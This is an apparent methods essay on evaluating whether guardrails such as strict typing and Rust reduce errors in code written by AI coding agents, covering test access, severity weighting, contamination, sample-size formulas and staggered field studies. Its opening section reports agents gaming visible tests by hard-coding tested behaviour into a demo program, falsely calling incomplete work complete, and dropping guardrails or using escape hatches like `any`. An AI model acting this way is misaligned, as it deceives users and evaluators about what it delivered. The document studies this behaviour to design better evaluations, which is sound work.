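An agent that can run the scoring tests may produce something that passes them but is not what the user requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a React table component as a reusable library in Angular, another web framework. The researchers scored each result with 222 tests that operated the table in a browser through a small demonstration program.

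In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other twelve runs, the agents could run the tests and see the names of the failing ones, but not the test code. The agents used the tests in eleven of these runs, and all eleven libraries passed 221 or 222.

In seven of the eleven, however, the agent had put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration program, and the matching part of the library was missing or unused. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, but the agent still described the work as complete.

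Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing one library's code for resizing columns with code that did nothing. All 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library had not contributed to the score. The same change to a library that the demonstration program did use broke 12 of the 29 tests.

All three Claude runs without access to the tests turned on TypeScript's strict mode and wrote their own tests. Of the six with access, one turned on strict mode and none wrote tests. Letting an agent see its score may therefore lead it to drop guardrails that the score doesn't reward.

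This was one task and 18 runs, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. That is still enough reason to keep the scoring tests where the agent cannot access them. The experimenter should also check that the delivered code contains what the task called for, and disable a few important parts of it to see whether the tests fail.

### Counting errors by what they could do

The evaluation should also run working exploits against the finished programs, as BaxBench does, and run them identically against every arm. A new set is best, since AI-written exploits exposed many flaws that BaxBench's original ones missed.

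Each error then needs a label for its severity, on a scale fixed before the first run, and another for whether the guardrail could have prevented it. A strict type checker could prevent a crash on a missing value but could not catch a missing permission check. As with Android's Rust, an equal fall in preventable and unpreventable errors would suggest that something other than the guardrail was responsible.

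An evaluation should account for the severity of errors as well as their number. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 runs without a checker leave 60 minor type errors and 20 missing permission checks. Another 1,000 runs with a checker leave 10 minor type errors but 25 missing permission checks, because the agents spent part of their budget on satisfying the checker. The number of errors falls from 80 to 35, but if a missing permission check counts ten times as much as a minor type error, the weighted total is 260 in both arms. People will disagree about the weights, so the evaluation should report the raw counts beside the total.

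The evaluation should count escape hatches separately, because an agent can pass a checker by avoiding it. In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) found that agents working on TypeScript projects were nine times as likely as people to use `any`. If the code in arm A is full of `any`, the difference between A and B may be small because the agents switched off most of the guardrail rather than because the guardrail is useless.

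An evaluation needs to do more than count uses of the `unsafe` keyword. *Heimdall* (2026) tests models on translating eBPF programs from C to Rust with Aya, a library that gives such programs typed functions for calling the kernel. Every model produced programs that passed the kernel's verifier but bypassed Aya's typed functions. Some programs converted the number that identifies a kernel function directly into a pointer to it. Others read text from memory and ignored the result showing whether the read had worked, as the original C code did. A search for `unsafe` would miss the ignored result, so the researchers wrote rules to detect each pattern.

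A script should count the `unsafe` code, rather than a language model. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) uses a script to count `unsafe` blocks and the lines inside them, and reports that two GPT models usually identified correctly whether `unsafe` code had decreased but got the numbers wrong.

Some labels need judgement, and an AI judge can supply them cheaply if people check a sample. The 2014 GitHub study showed that unchecked labels can distort results, and newer research has the same problem. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined pull requests that projects had refused and estimated what share their human authors had never meant to merge. The estimate rose from 5.3% with uncorrected labels to 28.7% after correction, with an interval from about 15% to 43%.

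Two people should independently label a random sample from every arm, including programs in which the judge found no error. The judge's error rates have to be estimated separately for each arm, because a judge that handles Python better than Rust will miss more errors in Rust and make Rust look safer than it is.

### Tasks the model has not seen

A model's training data may include a benchmark's answers, which is called contamination. Contamination can inflate scores and also distort a comparison of languages, because published solutions are more common in popular languages. An agent that reproduces the Python answer from its training data but has to work out the Rust one will make Python look safer.

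RustMizan tested how much training on a benchmark can raise a model's scores on it. Its benchmark contains 42 published memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust packages, in 173 versions that compile, and a model has to find the faulty lines. Training three open models on the benchmark raised their scores for finding those lines by 47 to 72 points, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed lines and false alarms.

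The researchers then changed the code without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables and rewriting loops. This cut the trained models' scores by 44 to 77 points, roughly as much as the training had added. The models had mostly learned the particular text rather than how to find bugs.

Four leading models that the researchers had not trained this way lost only 0.5 points on average from the same changes, a difference that could be due to chance. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because in one case Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled a vulnerability's catalogue number and line numbers that were not in its instructions.

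A guardrail experiment should therefore use new tasks, ideally taken from private projects or created after the models' training ended. If it has to reuse public tasks, running each one in its original form and an altered form would show how much memorization contributes to the results in each language.

### How many runs

Suppose 10% of runs without the checker leave a serious error, and the experiment should be able to detect a fall to 7%. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance (the power) of detecting one that does. Those choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

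```
runs per arm  =  (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.03²  ≈  1,350
```

This assumes that every run is independent, but ten runs of the same task are not. An agent that forgets a permission check once will often forget it again. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the number of runs must grow by the design effect:

```
design effect  =  1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5  =  5.5
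runs per arm   =  1,350 × 5.5         ≈  7,400, on about 740 tasks
```

The real correlation may be higher. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming puzzles and ran each puzzle five times. The median correlation was 0.74, with a range of 0.59 to 0.95, and about 80% of puzzles ended in five passes or five failures. At a correlation of 0.74, the experiment would need more than 10,000 runs per arm. These figures are for passing a puzzle, so a pilot with two or three runs per task should measure the correlation for leaving a serious error.

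Pairing recovers most of the loss. If both arms do the same tasks, the comparison within each task cancels much of the variation in difficulty. How much depends on whether the tasks that are risky without the checker are also the risky ones with it. Suppose the correlation between a task's risk in one arm and its risk in the other is 0.8. Half of the variance in each arm comes from the task, which is 0.0450 without the checker and 0.0326 with it, and the other half comes from chance. Miller's formula then gives:

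```
variation of the effect between tasks  =  0.0450 + 0.0326 − 2 × 0.8 × √(0.0450 × 0.0326)  =  0.0163
noise left after ten runs per task     =  (0.0450 + 0.0326) / 10                          =  0.0078
tasks                                  =  (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0163 + 0.0078) / 0.03²      ≈  210
```

The table compares designs that could all detect the same fall from 10% to 7%.

| Design | Tasks to write | Runs per arm |
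|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each arm, ten runs each | 1,480 | 7,400 |
| Same tasks, correlation 0.5 between arms, ten runs each | 410 | 4,100 |
| Same tasks, correlation 0.8 between arms, ten runs each | 210 | 2,100 |
| Same tasks, correlation 0.8 between arms, one run each | 820 | 820 |

The last row uses the fewest runs but needs four times as many tasks as the row above it. Each task needs its own hidden tests and exploits, so running a smaller set of tasks ten times will usually take less work.

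With one run per task in each arm, the usual analysis is McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass-or-fail results. The test ignores tasks that had the same result in both arms. If 45 tasks had a serious error only without the checker and 20 only with it, the test gives the chance that 65 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which is about 3 in 1,000. With repeated runs, the researcher should instead average each task's results within each arm and analyse one difference per task.

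Researchers have wrongly treated runs on the same task as independent in recent experiments with agents. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports that its original plan did this with 468 pairs of runs per model, which came from only 36 tasks. The design effect was between 2.4 and 12.4, depending on the model and outcome.

Pooling several models can also make the sample look larger than it is. In the pilot data of *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), three models reviewed the same code changes. Treating their reviews as independent gave a statistically significant result (p = 0.044). Allowing for the shared changes raised the p-value to 0.19, and allowing for shared projects raised it to 0.25. A guardrail experiment should still use several models, to learn whether the effect carries over from one to another.

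This kind of experiment is impractical for studying rare errors, because detecting a fall from 1 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 2,000 would take about 47,000 independent runs per arm. Many of the worst vulnerabilities are probably at least that rare, so studying them requires real software with many users.

### Following real teams

A company that plans to turn on strict checking everywhere can estimate its effect by having teams switch at different times. The teams that haven't switched yet show what would have happened without the change. Researchers have used this design, called staggered adoption, to study the adoption of coding agents, and it would work as well for guardrails. The date of the switch would be easier to find for guardrails, because turning on strict mode changes a settings file in the project's history.

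*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) follows Java projects for 13 months, from six months before the month of adoption to six months after it. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that adopters and non-adopters would have changed alike if nobody had adopted. Similar trends before adoption make this more believable but can't prove it. The study also shows why the causal diagram matters in field studies. Its main outcome, design flaws per thousand lines, would improve if agents simply added a lot of plain code.

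The choice of comparison teams needs care when the benefit grows with time. Suppose three teams each start with 10 serious errors a month, and each team's count falls by 2 in every period after it adopts the checker:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, adopts at the start of period 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Team B, adopts at the start of period 3 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Team C, has not adopted | 10 | 10 | 10 |

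Team B improves by 2 in period 3. Team A also improves by 2 because it is still benefiting from its earlier switch, so a researcher who compared B with A would conclude that the checker did nothing for B. Comparing B with team C gives the correct answer. The traditional regression for such data mixes both comparisons. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) uses a newer estimator that avoids this problem, and matches each adopter with up to three similar projects that have the same main language.

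Matching can't remove every difference between projects. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reuses that kind of data, with 401 projects that started with autonomous agents and 606 matched controls, plus 117 projects that started with AI features in their editors and 73 controls. The paper warns that other engineering practices may accompany the one under study. For example, a team that turns on strict checking may start reviewing code more carefully in the same month.

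A company can improve on matching by randomizing the order in which teams adopt the guardrails and asking them to change nothing else. It also knows which code its agents wrote, whereas outsiders have to rely on markers, and the marked code may be unrepresentative. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* finds that agents that disclosed their involvement created new components in 34.0% of pull requests, compared with 21.4% for people. It found no robust difference between undisclosed agents and people in the kinds of change they made. A sample of marked commits would therefore contain too much new code.

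Researchers should then search every team's code for bugs equally hard. For AI searches, this means the same models, the same spending and the same number of audits per component. Momeu and Sen found that agents that can read a project's list of known bugs repeat what it contains, so the agents should not have access to these lists.

Planting known faults in each team's code would test whether the same search effort finds the same share of faults. If a search finds 16 of 20 planted faults in one team's code and 8 of 20 in another's, it probably also finds about twice as large a share of the first team's natural faults. The raw counts of natural faults then can't be compared directly, but dividing them by 0.8 and 0.4 would give fairer totals. This correction is rough because planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

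The evaluation should count the vulnerabilities found in each component within 12 months of its own release, so that it compares code of the same age. Android's published figures don't do this. Some memory bugs stay hidden for years, so a longer window would be better if the company can wait.

### Cost, realism and changing models

The experiment is affordable. Suppose a task with hidden tests and exploits costs $500 to prepare and a run costs $5, which is within the range that Acher and Jézéquel estimated for their chess programs in mainstream languages. Preparing the 210 tasks for the paired design would cost $105,000, and the runs would cost $21,000 per model. With three models, arms A and B would cost $168,000 in total, about as much as the 11 days of work on Bun at Anthropic's public prices. Each extra arm would add $31,500.

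A smaller experiment can be enough for a team that cares only about large effects. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) used 1,650 agent sessions to test four features of agents' instruction files. Its planned 50 runs per condition were enough to detect a change of 15 percentage points with at least 98% power, but a change of 10 points was harder to detect for some features.

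Critics will also object that the tasks are artificial. Hanenberg's results depended heavily on how many type errors his group had planted, and an experimenter who picks tasks by hand can produce almost any result. Drawing tasks at random from a company's past feature requests would remove that choice. Some tasks should also consist of several changes in a row, since types may help most when an agent returns to code it wrote earlier but no longer has in its context. Even then, an agent in a container doesn't face real users or attackers, so the field study has to test whether the result holds outside the container.

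The most serious objection is that the models will be out of date before anyone publishes the results. The 4,200 runs for one model would finish in under two days if each took an hour and 100 ran at a time. Writing the tasks and labelling the errors takes months, but researchers can reuse most of that work for the next model.

Researchers could rerun the experiment with each new generation of models and publish the series. If the gap between arms A and B shrank from three points to one as they improved, that trend would be more useful than any single estimate. The private tasks would have to stay private. Companies withdraw old models, so at least one model in the series should have public weights, which researchers can keep and run again years later.
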